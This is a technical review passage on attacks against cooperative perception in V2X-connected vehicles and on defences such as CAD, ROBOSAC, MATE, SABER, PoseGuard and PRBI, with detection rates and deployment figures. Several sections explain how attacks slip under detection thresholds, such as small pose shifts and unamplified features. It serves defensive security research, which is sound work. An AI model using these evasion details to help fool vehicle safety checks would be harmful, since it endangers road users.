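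Two numbers describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases it flags. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a check that flagged one case in twenty at random would score 5% on both.

### Limits set by physics

The simplest check rejects impossible values, such as the speed of more than 580 km/h that a Volkswagen reported near Munich. Software can also compare successive messages. If a car's reported positions are 20 metres apart after half a second, its reported speed should be about 40 metres per second. If an insider works out a consistent path for a ghost vehicle, its messages will pass all of these tests.

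Receivers can check raw lidar points against the stricter geometry of laser beams. The program CARLO measures how much of the space inside a detected box the beams seem to have passed through, and flags boxes that are too empty to hold a solid object. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested it on their own raw-point attack, it detected 77.7% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%.

They then changed the attack so that fewer than 30% of the false points lay behind a surface. CARLO's detection rate fell to 63.8% and its false alarms rose to 14.7%, while the attack's success rate dropped by only 5.6%. When no beam passed through the fake object at all, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still worked in more than 70% of cases. An attacker who can simulate a lidar can pass a check based on how lidars work, so checks based on physical limits are mostly useful against faulty equipment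 and careless attackers.

### The receiver's own sensors

A receiver should be able to reject a ghost lorry on a stretch of road it can see, because an attacker in another car has no direct influence over the receiver's sensors. How reliably it does so depends on the accuracy of its detectors. A defence called LIFE, designed for attacks on single cars, matches the objects in a camera image with those in lidar data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used it to compare the receiver's camera with lidar points from other cars. It detected about 80% of the raw-point attacks, but its false-alarm rate was 26%, because a mistake by either detector about a distant object could trigger an alarm.

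CAD (Collaborative Anomaly Detection), a defence by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, includes a simpler test based on a map of where objects can and cannot be. Each car discards the lidar points that come from the ground and groups the rest into clusters. It marks the outline of each cluster as occupied and the ground between the lidar and the nearest cluster in each direction as free. Anything hidden behind a cluster or more than 50 metres away is unknown. The map comes directly from the lidar points, so it doesn't depend on the neural network that the attacker is trying to fool.

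### Shared maps of free and occupied space

In CAD, cars also send these maps to one another. Each map includes an estimate of how every object is moving, so the receiver can adjust all the maps to the same moment before comparing them. In a test with small timing errors, this adjustment raised the detection rate for added objects from 35% to 60%.

The receiver's software first looks for places that one map shows as free and another as occupied. An attacker can avoid this check by sending a map that matches the others. The software then merges the maps and compares the result with its final list of objects. A detected box in free space suggests a ghost, and an occupied patch without a box suggests a hidden object. This check is much harder to avoid, because an attack must change the final list to have any effect, and the changed list will then conflict with the maps from honest vehicles.

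The paper's main result is that CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Detection rates for individual attacks were lower, between 81% and 84%, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 6%.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also measured how much the neighbours' maps contribute. The rates below are so low for removed objects because they count every detection error in the scene, including errors outside the maps' range that no attack caused.

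| Attack | All shared maps | Receiver's own map only |
|---|---|---|
| Object added to raw points | 80.9% | 71.7% |
| Object removed from raw points | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Object added to features | 80.1% | 70.4% |
| Object removed from features | 42.5% | 28.7% |
| Object added to object list | 84.8% | 78.1% |

Most of the protection came from the receiver's own lidar, but the targets were all within 30 metres of the receiver. Reports from neighbouring cars would matter more in places its sensors could not cover. In the right-turn scene at Mcity, the honest third car exposed the ghost in the receiver's blind spot when it was 15 metres away.

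CAD was also fast enough to be useful. One round of checking took 92 milliseconds, and in the Mcity recordings the warning came at least 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

CAD can't detect a false report about a place that no honest car can see. The attack by Tao and colleagues got most of its ghosts past CAD this way. Small objects cause more false alarms, with a rate of about 14% for pedestrians. An alarm shows only that two sources disagree, so the software still has to determine which is right and what the car should do.

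### Comparing boxes, features and track records

Yiming Li and co-authors proposed a different approach, ROBOSAC, in 2023. The receiver picks a random group of neighbours, runs its detector with their data, and compares the detected boxes with those from its own sensors. It accepts the group if the two sets are similar enough and otherwise picks another. With four neighbours, one of them an attacker, only one of the four possible groups of three excludes the attacker, so the receiver would need four tries on average.

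The receiver measures similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of boxes in both sets divided by the number of distinct boxes across them. Suppose the receiver detects 10 objects alone and 20 with the help of honest neighbours. The index is 10/20, or 0.5, and the threshold has to be lower than that or the receiver would reject honest neighbours for reporting objects it had missed. If an attacker adds one ghost object, the index becomes 10/21, or 0.48, so a threshold low enough to accept the honest group will almost certainly accept the group with the attacker too.

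MADE (2023) tests each neighbour separately. It compares what the receiver detects alone with what it detects using the neighbour's data, and measures how much the neighbour's features differ from those predicted by a model calibrated on honest data. LUCIA, which Wang, Muller and colleagues published with their SOMBRA attack, measures how much each car's features differ from the others' and reduces the attention given to the car that differs most.

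MATE, which R. Spencer Hallyburton and Miroslav Pajic introduced in 2025, keeps a trust score for each car over time. Every car declares which area it can see. A car's score rises when it reports objects that match the shared picture, and falls when it leaves out an object it should have seen. MATE also scores how likely each object is to exist, and gives more weight to reports from trusted cars.

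### A shift too small to notice

These defences look for large contradictions. Zhang, Zhang and Mao designed their pose-shift attack to stay below the thresholds.

Receivers' checks can miss an attack that slightly shifts a real car's apparent position. CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres because honest maps never match perfectly. A ghost car in an empty lane covers about 8 square metres of free space, but a real car that appears half a metre to one side covers only 2. ROBOSAC and MATE treat two boxes as the same object if they overlap enough, and the car's real and shifted boxes still overlap with an IoU of 0.6. LUCIA averages differences over about 140,000 cells, and the attack changes only around 50 of them. The attacker's trust score fell from 0.509 to 0.494, too little to affect the result.

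The same researchers proposed PoseGuard, which checks objects one at a time. It first selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the receiver's, then keeps those whose position changes when the receiver adds shared data to its own. It then compares the cars' features only in the small area around each remaining object, where a difference of 50 cells is easier to detect than it would be among 140,000.

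The table gives detection rates when every defence has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Defence | Simulated, shifts of 0.5–2 m | Simulated, shifts up to 0.5 m | Real recordings, shifts of 0.5–2 m | Real recordings, shifts up to 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 5–13% | 21.5% | 5.5–6.5% |
| LUCIA | 7–10% | 5–9% | 6.5% | 4.4% |
| MADE | 8–9% | 7–8% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 58–84% | 80.5% | 49–53% |

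ROBOSAC and MATE detected the attack at most 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. PoseGuard did far better than any other method and flagged the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs in CARLA, while adding less than 5 milliseconds per frame. But its rates in the table cover only the last of its three steps and assume that the first two had already picked out the right object. The second step also requires the receiver to have detected the object itself, so that there is something to compare.

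A more serious weakness is that PoseGuard mostly detects how strongly the attacker amplifies the false features. Without amplification, the attack is less accurate, but PoseGuard rarely detects it. On the real recordings, the unamplified attack still moved the box close to the intended position in 58% of cases, compared with 76% for the full attack, and PoseGuard detected only 9% of the unamplified attempts. An attacker who knew about PoseGuard could therefore avoid most of its protection by accepting a lower success rate, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao call it "not an assured cure".

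### How correct reports hide a false one

Trust scores that build up over time often miss an attacker who keeps lying. Liu and colleagues call the cause evidence dilution, and it affects any score that pools a car's reports about different objects.

In its simplest form, a trust score starts with one imaginary correct report and one imaginary false one, then counts the real ones:

trust = (1 + correct reports) / (2 + all reports)

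Suppose a car reports 20 real objects correctly in every frame and adds one ghost. After *t* frames, its pooled trust is:

(1 + 20*t*) / (2 + 21*t*)

This score is 0.948 after 10 frames and 0.952 after 100, and it then stays above 0.95 however long other cars watch. A separate score for the ghost alone would be 1/(2 + *t*) after *t* frames, which is 0.08 at *t* = 10 and keeps falling.

Penalizing false reports more heavily also causes more false alarms, because honest cars make mistakes too. In tests by Liu and colleagues, quadrupling MATE's extra penalty for disagreement raised its detection of a single ghost from 11% to 36%, but its false-alarm rate also rose from 10% to 32%, so MATE could still barely tell the attacker from the honest cars.

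#### A separate score for each object

The same team's alternative, SABER, keeps MATE's overall score and adds a second stage. When a car repeatedly disagrees with the others about one nearby object, this stage starts a separate score for that car's reports on that object. The car's overall trust can't be higher than its lowest separate score, so being right about 20 other objects can't make up for a low score on one.

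SABER also ignores the suspected car's own reports when it checks whether the object exists. When the researchers counted those reports as evidence, detection of ghosts fell from 100% to zero at the same threshold.

The tests of SABER used 688 cases from OPV2V, with three to five connected vehicles. The attacker behaved honestly for ten frames and then attacked for ten. The table shows the results for attacks on a single object.

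| Attack | MATE: detected | MATE: false alarms | SABER: detected | SABER: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost added to object list | 11.4% | 10.1% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Real object left off object list | 97.2% | 14.5% | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Ghost added through features | 34.3% | 20.7% | 87.6% | 1.4% |
| Real object removed through features | 94.7% | 26.0% | 85.9% | 1.3% |

The first row matters most for the standardised perception messages, because ghosts are the easier attack to make on object lists. MATE detected more removals, but in the object-list tests it also flagged about 22% of honest cars before any attack began.

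The other defences did poorly against the targeted feature attacks. When the attack added a ghost object, LUCIA detected 27.1% of attacks with a 27.4% false alarm rate, and ROBOSAC rejected 1.9% of both attackers and honest cars. LUCIA did much better against SOMBRA, detecting 90.9% of attacks with a 3.3% false alarm rate, because SOMBRA changes the whole feature map.

SABER's main weakness is that it detects attacks slowly. When a ghost on an object list lasted only 5 frames, or half a second, SABER detected 1.2% of the attacks. It detected 27% after 7 frames and all of them after 10. The pose-shift attack needs only three frames, although half a second may be too short to fool a careful tracker. SABER would probably also miss the pose-shift attack because it counts overlapping boxes as agreement. An attacker could also switch from one object to another before any single score fell far enough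 for SABER to detect the attack.

The test cases were favourable because at least two honest cars could see the place where each ghost appeared. With only one honest witness, SABER may receive contradictory reports from two equally trusted cars and have no way to choose between them.

### Reputation across different events

A strategic insider can use the same dilution in event warnings by sending true reports that don't hinder its attack and lying only when a false report would matter. With the simple formula above, a car that has sent 50 true warnings about minor hazards has a trust score of 0.98, and one false emergency-braking warning lowers it only to 0.96.

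Designers could use separate trust scores for different kinds of event, or have an accurate report of a roadside breakdown raise a car's score less than one of emergency braking. But serious events are rare, so most honest cars would have almost no record of reporting them. Lowering a car's score sharply after one false emergency warning would limit repeated attacks but not prevent the first.

Local reputation is weaker still when cars change pseudonyms, because a dishonest car can start again with a neutral score after each change. Penalising the car lastingly therefore requires an authority that can stop issuing certificates to it. ETSI's TS 103 759 standardises how cars report suspicious senders to such an authority. Its first edition, published in 2023, covered state messages but not perception messages, so a car that detected a false object had no equivalent standard way to submit its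 evidence.

### When a check blames an honest car

Every defence that compares vehicles' reports treats a vehicle that disagrees with the others as probably dishonest. Liu and colleagues' TrustFlip attack exploits this with the deceptive objects that a lidar detects from the side but misses from directly behind. The car behind the object honestly reports an empty road while its neighbours honestly report a vehicle, so the defence treats the car behind as dishonest. The attacker sends no messages and needs no credentials.

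The table shows how often each defence wrongly flagged the honest car, first with an ordinary vehicle and then with the most effective deceptive object in the same position. For CAD, the figure is the share of frames in which it reported a conflict at the object's position. The last column shows the effect of TrustReflect, the researchers' remedy.

| Defence and setting | Ordinary vehicle | Deceptive object | Deceptive object, with TrustReflect |
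|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, object lists | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MADE, AttFusion | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| CAD, object lists | not measured | 50.8% | 0.5% |
| LUCIA, AttFusion | 31.7% | 39.1% | 8.3% |
| LUCIA, Where2comm | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| MATE, object lists, V2X-Real | 27.8% | 55.2% | 24.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 87.76%, in the first row, applies to one defence with one detector. With a different detector, MATE rated the honest car as untrustworthy in 42.9% of scenarios, compared with 19.7% for an ordinary vehicle. On V2X-Real, tracking noise caused MATE to rate honest cars as untrustworthy more often and the targeted car less often.

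One disputed object hardly changes ROBOSAC's comparison of the whole scene, so ROBOSAC was barely affected, but it also misses single ghosts. Liu and colleagues describe this as a dilemma between sensitivity and attribution. A defence that reacts to one false object can usually be made to react to one honest disagreement, and a low rate of wrongly blamed cars may only mean that the defence detects very little.

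#### What the lost trust costs

Losing an honest car's data reduced accuracy less than one might expect from the high rates of suspicion. In the 87.76% case, average precision fell from 0.871 to 0.830. The largest drop, 6 percentage points, occurred with LUCIA and AttFusion, even though LUCIA flagged the honest car in 32.9% of frames, compared with 31.7% with an ordinary vehicle. LUCIA adjusts each car's influence continuously, so the honest car may have lost influence without crossing the threshold for suspicion. But the reshaped car was also harder to detect, which would lower average precision even without any loss of trust.

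To find the worst possible loss, the researchers excluded the targeted car from every frame of ordinary scenes. Average precision fell by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. When they chose scenarios where the targeted car contributed information no other car had, the attack lowered average precision by up to 13 points.

TrustFlip is also hard to carry out, which the rates don't reflect. To design the object, the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the detector and the defence. The attacker must then keep the object directly in front of the chosen car while other connected cars observe from the side. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on trust only in simulated scenes and altered recordings.

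#### TrustReflect

TrustReflect works because the car behind the object can often detect a problem in its own data. For example, its detector may find nothing where its occupancy map suggests something unusual. Each car runs the defence on its own data before sending it and marks any doubtful area as uncertain. Receivers then leave that area out when they calculate trust. The method adds one field to the message and requires no retraining.

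The remedy nearly eliminated wrongful suspicion under CAD and returned it to its normal level under MADE. It was less effective under MATE, where the honest car was still wrongly suspected in 28.6% of scenarios, compared with 9.5% for an ordinary vehicle under the same remedy. Accuracy improved in most cases, but usually by less than 3 points.

A dishonest car could also mark an area as uncertain to avoid reporting a real pedestrian that no other car had detected, and it would lose no trust by doing so. No check can easily distinguish this deliberate omission from real uncertainty, and Liu and colleagues exclude it from their threat model. Marking an area as uncertain would not help the car add a ghost, because receivers ignore its data from that area.

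### When the receiver or the majority is compromised

Most defences treat the receiver's own data as correct, but an attacker may be interfering with its lidar. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption and used the previous frame as the reference. Traffic changes little in a fraction of a second, so detections from successive frames should be similar. They measured a Jaccard index between frames of about 0.8 without an attack and rarely above 0.3 during one.

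When the index drops, PRBI divides all the vehicles, including the receiver, into two groups and compares each group's detections with the last good frame. The results also indicate how many attackers there are. The chance that a random group contains none of *k* attackers is roughly 1 in 2^*k*, so if about a quarter of the checks give a normal result, there are probably two attackers. Over several frames, the software identifies the cars that are never in a group that gives a normal result.

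With five vehicles, PRBI identified every attacker and needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. With two attackers and the fusion model V2VNet, three kinds of attack reduced average precision from 0.81 to between 0.11 and 0.17. PRBI raised average precision to between 0.69 and 0.72, recovering 79.4% to 86.9% of the loss. A car working alone scored 0.56.

These attacks disrupted the entire scene. If an attacker instead added one ghost to a scene with 20 objects, the index would be 20/21, or 0.95, so PRBI would probably not detect it. PRBI also depends on the first frame being correct. An attacker who was already active at that point, or who changed the picture slowly enough for each frame to resemble the last, could corrupt the reference. Larger groups also take longer to check. PRBI needed about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, which is 50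 seconds at ten frames a second.

Several attackers can also agree with one another and make the honest cars look like the exception. GLST, a defence developed by He and colleagues to address this, compares each neighbour's features with the receiver's over the whole map, in small areas, and by the layout of the objects. With four attackers using the Pretend Benign attack, it kept average precision at 0.69 at an IoU threshold of 0.3, while defences that rely on a single comparison did much worse. The attackers in this test worked independently, so it doesn't show how GLST would perform against a group that coordinated its false reports. GLST also returns to using the receiver's own data as the reference, which is reasonable against dishonest neighbours but doesn't help if the receiver's lidar is the target.

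### Proof that the software ran unaltered

Another approach is to prevent an insider from using modified software to change a car's data before the car signs it. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the car's owner can't easily read or change, can sign a statement identifying the software that produced a message. A receiver could then reject object lists from modified programs.

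Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider such hardware difficult to deploy and note that attackers can sometimes infer its secrets, for example from timing or power use. Zhang, Zhang and Mao add that checking the signed statements may take too long for messages that arrive every tenth of a second. A designer could reduce the delay by checking the software once per journey, but would then have to ensure that nobody changed it afterwards.

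Zero-knowledge proofs offer a similar guarantee through mathematics. A car could prove that an approved detector had produced its object list from some set of lidar data, without revealing that data. But the proof covers only the calculation, so it would still be valid if the owner had replaced the lidar data beforehand or if someone had used a laser to create a false object. Having the lidar sign its own readings would address the replaced data but not the laser attack, because the sensor would be signing an accurate record of false light. These proofs are strongest against an owner who modifies software, and they don't protect against deceptive objects, false satellite signals or laser interference.

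### Saving bandwidth removes the evidence

Nearly all these checks need several cars to describe the same place, but designers try to remove such duplicate reports from a crowded radio channel. Under ETSI's optional rules for omitting objects that others have recently reported, a receiver may get one report of a lorry instead of three.

The rules also make a missing report harder to interpret. MATE and SABER lower a car's score if it fails to report an object in its declared view. If honest cars regularly omit objects to save space, the software has to treat a missing report as neutral, or it will penalise cars for following the rules. This weakens the main evidence against a ghost, which is that cars with a clear view of its reported location don't report it.

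Feature-level sharing has the same problem. Where2comm and similar systems send only the parts of the feature map that seem most informative. He and colleagues point out that this leaves less overlapping data to compare, and that an attacker can make false features look informative enough to be sent and used. Features showing an empty stretch of road count as uninformative, so a neighbour may not send them, even though a receiver needs them to reject a ghost object.

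The maps that CAD relies on could carry that missing evidence, but each is about 10 kilobytes. Sending ten a second would take 800 kilobits per second, ten times as much as a list of 20 objects, and seven or eight cars would fill an ITS-G5 channel with maps alone. ETSI's messages can already describe free space in a simpler form, and cars could send these descriptions only for places where a reported object would make someone brake. They could also exempt such objects from the omission rules. Either change would use the limited capacity where a false report could do the most harm, but cars would first have to agree on which objects would make someone brake, and an insider would take part in that decision too.

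## What the simulation results assume about real roads

Most of the attacks and checks described so far come from scenes in which several connected cars share detailed data over a good radio link, and the receiving car acts on the result. Hardly any traffic in late 2026 meets these conditions. Some of the differences protect drivers, others help an attacker, and a few do both.

| What studies commonly assume | What real roads offer | Effect on attacks |
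|---|---|---|
| Several connected cars are nearby | About 1% of cars in Europe have the radio | Harder to find a target, easier to deceive one |
| All cars run the same perception model | Models differ between manufacturers | Harder for attacks on features, no change for object lists |
| Cars share features | The standards provide for object lists | Much harder to hide an object that others report, easier to add a ghost |
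| Messages arrive quickly and reliably | Messages arrive late or get lost | Harder to control an attack precisely, easier to do harm by blocking or delaying messages |
| Cars know their positions accurately | Errors of a metre or more are common | Harder to place a false object precisely, easier to pass it off as an honest error |
| The scene suits the attack | Suitable moments are uncommon | Harder against a random car, little change for an attacker who can wait |
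| The receiver acts on remote data | Most cars only warn the driver | Much harder to cause a crash |

These conditions also affect one another. For example, losing a message matters much more when only one car reports a pedestrian than when four do.

### Which cars broadcast

Europe has the clearest figures. By December 2025, Volkswagen had produced 2.3 million vehicles there with direct V2X radio, according to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025) by CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. The radio is standard in the ID.7 and optional in eight other Volkswagen models, including the Golf and the ID.4. Some Cupra cars and Volkswagen vans also have it.

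In April 2026, Traffic Technology Today reported figures from the Toyota engineer Juan Alamo of 2.5 million equipped vehicles on European roads and about 3,000 roadside units. The European Union has roughly 250 million cars, so about 1% of them can broadcast. The share that does broadcast is probably lower, because Volkswagen owners have to activate the service.

If both totals are right, about nine in ten of Europe's equipped vehicles come from one group. That makes a software flaw common to most of them more plausible than in a mixed fleet. It doesn't make the attacks on shared features more realistic, because these cars don't send features to each other.

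The cars exchange their positions and hazard warnings, which correspond to the state message and the event warning. No manufacturer seems to have put perception messages into ordinary production cars. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Driving Trust, Interoperability and Progress of C-ITS for safety, ADAS & AD* presents cooperative driver assistance as the next stage after hazard warnings, and describes exact "triggering conditions" for sending a warning. These conditions make unaltered cars more reliable, but they don't stop an owner who has altered the software that applies them from sending false warnings.

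Roadside equipment is also spreading. According to Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety*, Germany's motorway operator has equipped more than 1,000 roadworks trailers to send messages to cars, and roadside units cover the whole Austrian motorway network. A car may therefore receive more messages from roadworks than from other cars.

Europe's main safety rating gives manufacturers only a small incentive to add direct radio. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), a car can earn up to 3 of 40 points by sending and receiving warnings of local hazards, such as broken-down vehicles and wrong-way drivers. The receiving car only has to inform its driver. A car that exchanges these warnings only through a mobile connection to a shared cloud can earn 2.5 points, so adding direct radio would earn it at most another half point.

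In the United States, the hazard alerts carmakers advertise seem to come mostly through company servers. Volkswagen (2024) announced alerts about disabled vehicles and emergency responders as part of a subscription for most of its recent American models. Walford (2026), in *Connected Car News*, reports that Mazda is working with the motoring organisation AAA and the company HAAS Alert on similar notifications. To falsify these alerts, an attacker would probably have to deceive or break into an online service rather than alter a nearby car.

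General Motors put an early version of direct radio in one Cadillac model in 2017, but in 2020 the US communications regulator gave more than half of the V2X radio band to Wi-Fi and reserved the rest for cellular V2X. Public investment now goes mainly to infrastructure. The national plan aims to equip a quarter of the traffic-light junctions in the 75 largest metropolitan areas with V2X by 2028.

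China has chosen cellular V2X, and some manufacturers have sold cars with direct radio there since about 2020. How many of them broadcast is hard to determine because figures for "connected" cars often include any car with a mobile data connection.

There seems to be no public record of anyone using false V2X messages to attack ordinary traffic in any of these places. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because with so few receivers an attacker has had little to gain, and a driver who saw a false warning would probably assume it was a fault and forget it. The Volkswagen that transmitted a speed of more than 580 km/h near Munich became known only because researchers happened to be recording.

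### Few targets and few witnesses

The penetration rate, or share of vehicles equipped to communicate, affects both how many cars an attacker can reach and how many can contradict a false report. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, an audit by Zhao, Tang and Zhang (October 2026), cites an average rate of about 6% on a large real corridor. That figure comes from a study of connected-vehicle data for traffic management, so it probably counts cars that report to their manufacturers over the mobile network. The share with V2V radio may well be lower.

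Suppose an attacker has 19 other vehicles in radio range, and each has a 6% chance of being equipped, independently of the others. The chance that none of them is equipped is:

0.94¹⁹ ≈ 0.31

In 31% of cases, no vehicle is equipped, so the attacker has nobody to deceive. In 37%, exactly one vehicle is equipped, and its only connected neighbour is the attacker. In the remaining 32%, at least two vehicles are equipped, so one could in principle warn another.

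An honest witness must also be able to see the location given in the false report. If a quarter of vehicles can see it, each of the other 18 vehicles around a given receiver has a 1.5% chance of being both equipped and able to see it. The chance that none of the 18 is such a witness is 0.985¹⁸, or about 76%. The table gives this probability for other penetration rates.

| Penetration rate | No receiver in range | Exactly one receiver | Two or more receivers | A given receiver has no honest witness |
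|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 16% | 2% | 96% |
| 6% | 31% | 37% | 32% | 76% |
| 20% | 1% | 7% | 92% | 40% |
| 50% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 9% |

Low penetration therefore protects traffic as a whole much better than it protects a car that receives a false message. At today's European level of about 1%, most attackers would reach no connected cars, but a car they did reach would almost certainly have to rely on its own sensors to check the message.

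The tests of defences assume much more help than this. SABER, for example, had at least two honest witnesses to each ghost. The motorway simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues averaged 3.4 per vehicle at 50% penetration, and at 6% the same traffic would provide about 0.4.

When fewer honest cars can observe an area, an attacker can more easily add a false object but has fewer real reports to remove. If no honest car has reported a cyclist behind a van, there is no report to remove, so the attacker can only stay silent or falsely report that the space is empty.

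The calculation assumes that each vehicle's chance of having a radio is independent of the others', but in real traffic equipped cars cluster. They are more common where Volkswagen sells well, and every car in a platoon must have a radio by definition. An attacker can also choose where to attack, so the national average may be a poor estimate for a particular road.

Traffic lights are an exception to the idea that few connected cars means little danger. The congestion attack by Chen, Yin and colleagues worked because few cars were connected. If more were, the signal controller would receive more genuine reports and the attack would be harder.

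The share of cars with the radio will also rise slowly. Alamo gave a vehicle's lifespan as 11 to 16 years. Even if every new car had the radio from tomorrow, the share would grow by only about six to nine percentage points a year and take roughly five to eight years to reach 50%. Mohammadisarab and colleagues describe 50% as plausible in the near future, which looks optimistic while the radio is still optional in most models. Because cars last this long, those sold today, with today's checks, will still be receiving messages in the late 2030s.

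### An audit in which the attack hardly mattered

Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when one car in a well-connected group sends bad data, and found that it made almost no difference. They ran this test only on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, using feature-level sharing. Their audit also covered DAIR-V2X and V2X-Real, which come from real vehicles and roadside units. Researchers use all three datasets to measure the benefits of collective perception.

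The table gives average precision on 2,500 simulated frames, on a scale from 0 to 100 and at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Data the receiver used | Average precision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All vehicles and the roadside unit | 94.8 | |
| Everything except the roadside unit | 94.7 | −0.1 |
| One partner corrupted, no defence | 94.1 | −0.7 |
| Corrupted partner removed | 93.9 | −0.9 |
| Trust filter based on the roadside unit | 81.5 | −13.3 |
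| Trust filter based on the receiver's own data | 73.7 | −21.1 |
| The receiver's own sensors only | 88.4 | −6.4 |

A defence that always identified and removed the bad partner would have gained nothing. The two trust filters did far more damage than the attack. This seems to contradict the studies in which a single attacker hid its target more than 99% of the time.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of false data. Zhao and colleagues added random noise to one partner's features. The noise had three times the normal spread of the values, but they didn't design it to resemble a car or cancel one out. James Tu's untargeted 2021 attack, which calculated its changes against the detector, cut average precision to nearly 1% in a later rerun. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a calculated attack and that one might have changed their result.

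The choice of measure explains the rest. Suppose each frame contains 20 objects, and an attacker always hides one chosen object from an otherwise perfect detector. The attack succeeds every time, but the detector still finds 95% of the objects, so average precision falls by only about 5 points. If the attacker did this in one frame out of seven, average precision would fall by about 0.7 points, the same as in the audit. SOMBRA similarly hid nearly every target from AttFusion while average precision stayed high.

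The results are compatible because random corruption from one of several partners does little harm to detection overall, while a calculated attack can remove the one object that matters and leave the overall score high. The audit is good evidence that a broken radio or faulty sensor in one car need not ruin detection for the others, but it provides very little evidence about deliberate attackers.

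Its results also don't establish that trust filters in general lower scores by 13 to 21 points, though they do show that a badly fitted filter can do more harm than an attack. With either filter, the receiver scored below the 88.4 it achieved alone. Discarding too many honest partners can't be the whole explanation, because a receiver that discarded all of them would still have its own data and score near 88.4. A likely explanation is that the filters weakened or distorted features in ways the detector wasn't trained on.

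The trust scores distinguished honest partners from corrupted ones better than guessing would. The measure used, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen honest partner scores higher than a corrupted one, so guessing gives 0.5. The score based on the roadside unit reached 0.785, and errors in the receiver's own position didn't affect it. The score based on the receiver's data fell from 0.685 to 0.651 when the receiver's position was wrong. A fixed roadside unit may therefore be a better reference than a moving car, though the simulation gave the unit a perfectly accurate position.

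#### How crowded datasets make sharing look safer

Zhao and colleagues suggest that V2X-Sim offers so little opportunity for an attack because its roads are crowded with connected vehicles. Areas that only the roadside unit could see made up almost a quarter of the monitored space but held only 5.8% of the space that objects occupied, so nearly everything worth detecting was in view of some other vehicle. The researchers didn't test this explanation with lighter traffic, but it fits the small loss from removing the roadside unit.

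Sharing data improves detection more in recordings from real vehicles than in simulation. Adding one roadside unit raised the car detection score from 68.5 to 75.6 on DAIR-V2X, and published results for V2X-Real show an increase from 21.2 to 35.8 across vehicles, pedestrians and lorries. False data can also do more harm when a receiver depends more on what others share.

Real recordings can still misrepresent how many partners a car would have. In one part of V2X-Real, the receiver had no partner within 70 metres in 27% of 717 frames. In another part, it had none in 7 of 1,253 frames (0.6%) and two or more in 895 (71%). The counting method differed between the two parts, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, an attack or defence could perform differently depending on which part a study used.

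Roadside units also matter more when other connected cars are absent. In the test recordings, the unit added 5.9 points when it was the only partner and 1.8 when there were others. Part of that difference arose because the frames came from different places. In the one scene with both situations, the gains were 4.0 and 2.3 points. When few cars are connected, a deceived or compromised roadside unit would be a more serious problem than one such car among many, because many receivers would have nothing else to compare it with.

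### Delay and position errors can cause crashes without an attacker

Attack studies usually compare an attack with sharing that works well. In *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how a car drives when sharing works badly without an attack. They ran closed-loop simulations in CARLA, starting from 32 standard routes. To isolate perception errors, they kept only the routes the driving software could complete without a violation when it had perfect information.

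The partner was always a roadside unit, and the simulation placed a new one 12 metres ahead of the car every five seconds. In one set of runs, the unit's data arrived 500 to 1,000 milliseconds late. In another, its reported position was wrong by up to 0.6 metres in each horizontal direction and its orientation by up to 0.6 degrees. The table gives the share of routes with a collision.

| System | Normal conditions | Delayed data | Position error |
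|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sharing | 26.3% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| Object-level sharing | 26.3% | 36.8% | 31.6% |
| F-Cooper (features) | 31.6% | 31.6% | 42.1% |
| V2X-ViT (features) | 26.3% | 42.1% | 26.3% |
| Own sensors only | 36.8% | not affected | not affected |

Under good conditions, all four systems that shared data did better than the car on its own. Delay and position error each raised the four systems' average collision rate from 27.6% to 35.5%, removing most of that advantage. In three cases, the car collided more often than it would have without V2X.

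These differences come from very few crashes. All the percentages are multiples of one nineteenth, which suggests that 19 of the 32 routes remained. If so, one more route with a collision would raise a system's rate by 5.3 points, and the average rise of 7.9 points would represent six more collisions across 76 runs. The study is reasonable evidence that ordinary faults can make shared data dangerous, but it can't show which design handles these faults best.

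Guo and colleagues counted the detection errors in the last ten seconds of each route and compared routes with and without violations, which include collisions, leaving the road and failing to finish. In the runs with wrong positions, violations were most strongly linked to errors in which the shared data moved an object that the car's own sensors had located correctly. Each additional error of this kind was associated with about 17% higher odds of a violation. This doesn't prove that the errors caused the violations, but it suggests that small displacements deserve as much attention as ghosts and missing objects.

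This makes delay attractive to an attacker, since it requires neither valid keys nor a perception model. But the simulation used long delays of half a second to a second, which is five to ten times the normal interval between messages. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 7 to 14 metres in that time, and a receiver that checked when the data was measured would detect that it was old.

Unreliable radio hinders attacks that need precise control, and dropped data lowered attack success rates in the tests by Zhang, Jin and colleagues. But lost messages also make the lack of a second report weaker evidence that an object is a ghost, as do the rules for omitting objects.

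Radio losses matter more when fewer cars are connected. When Mohammadisarab and colleagues added realistic radio losses, the average number of reports the receiver got about each object fell from 3.4 to 2.8, which did little harm at short and medium distances. With an average of 0.4 reports, a lost message would usually be the only one about that object. Real measurements could show how often this happens, but Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026) note in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* that most assessments of V2X performance still use synthetic traffic.

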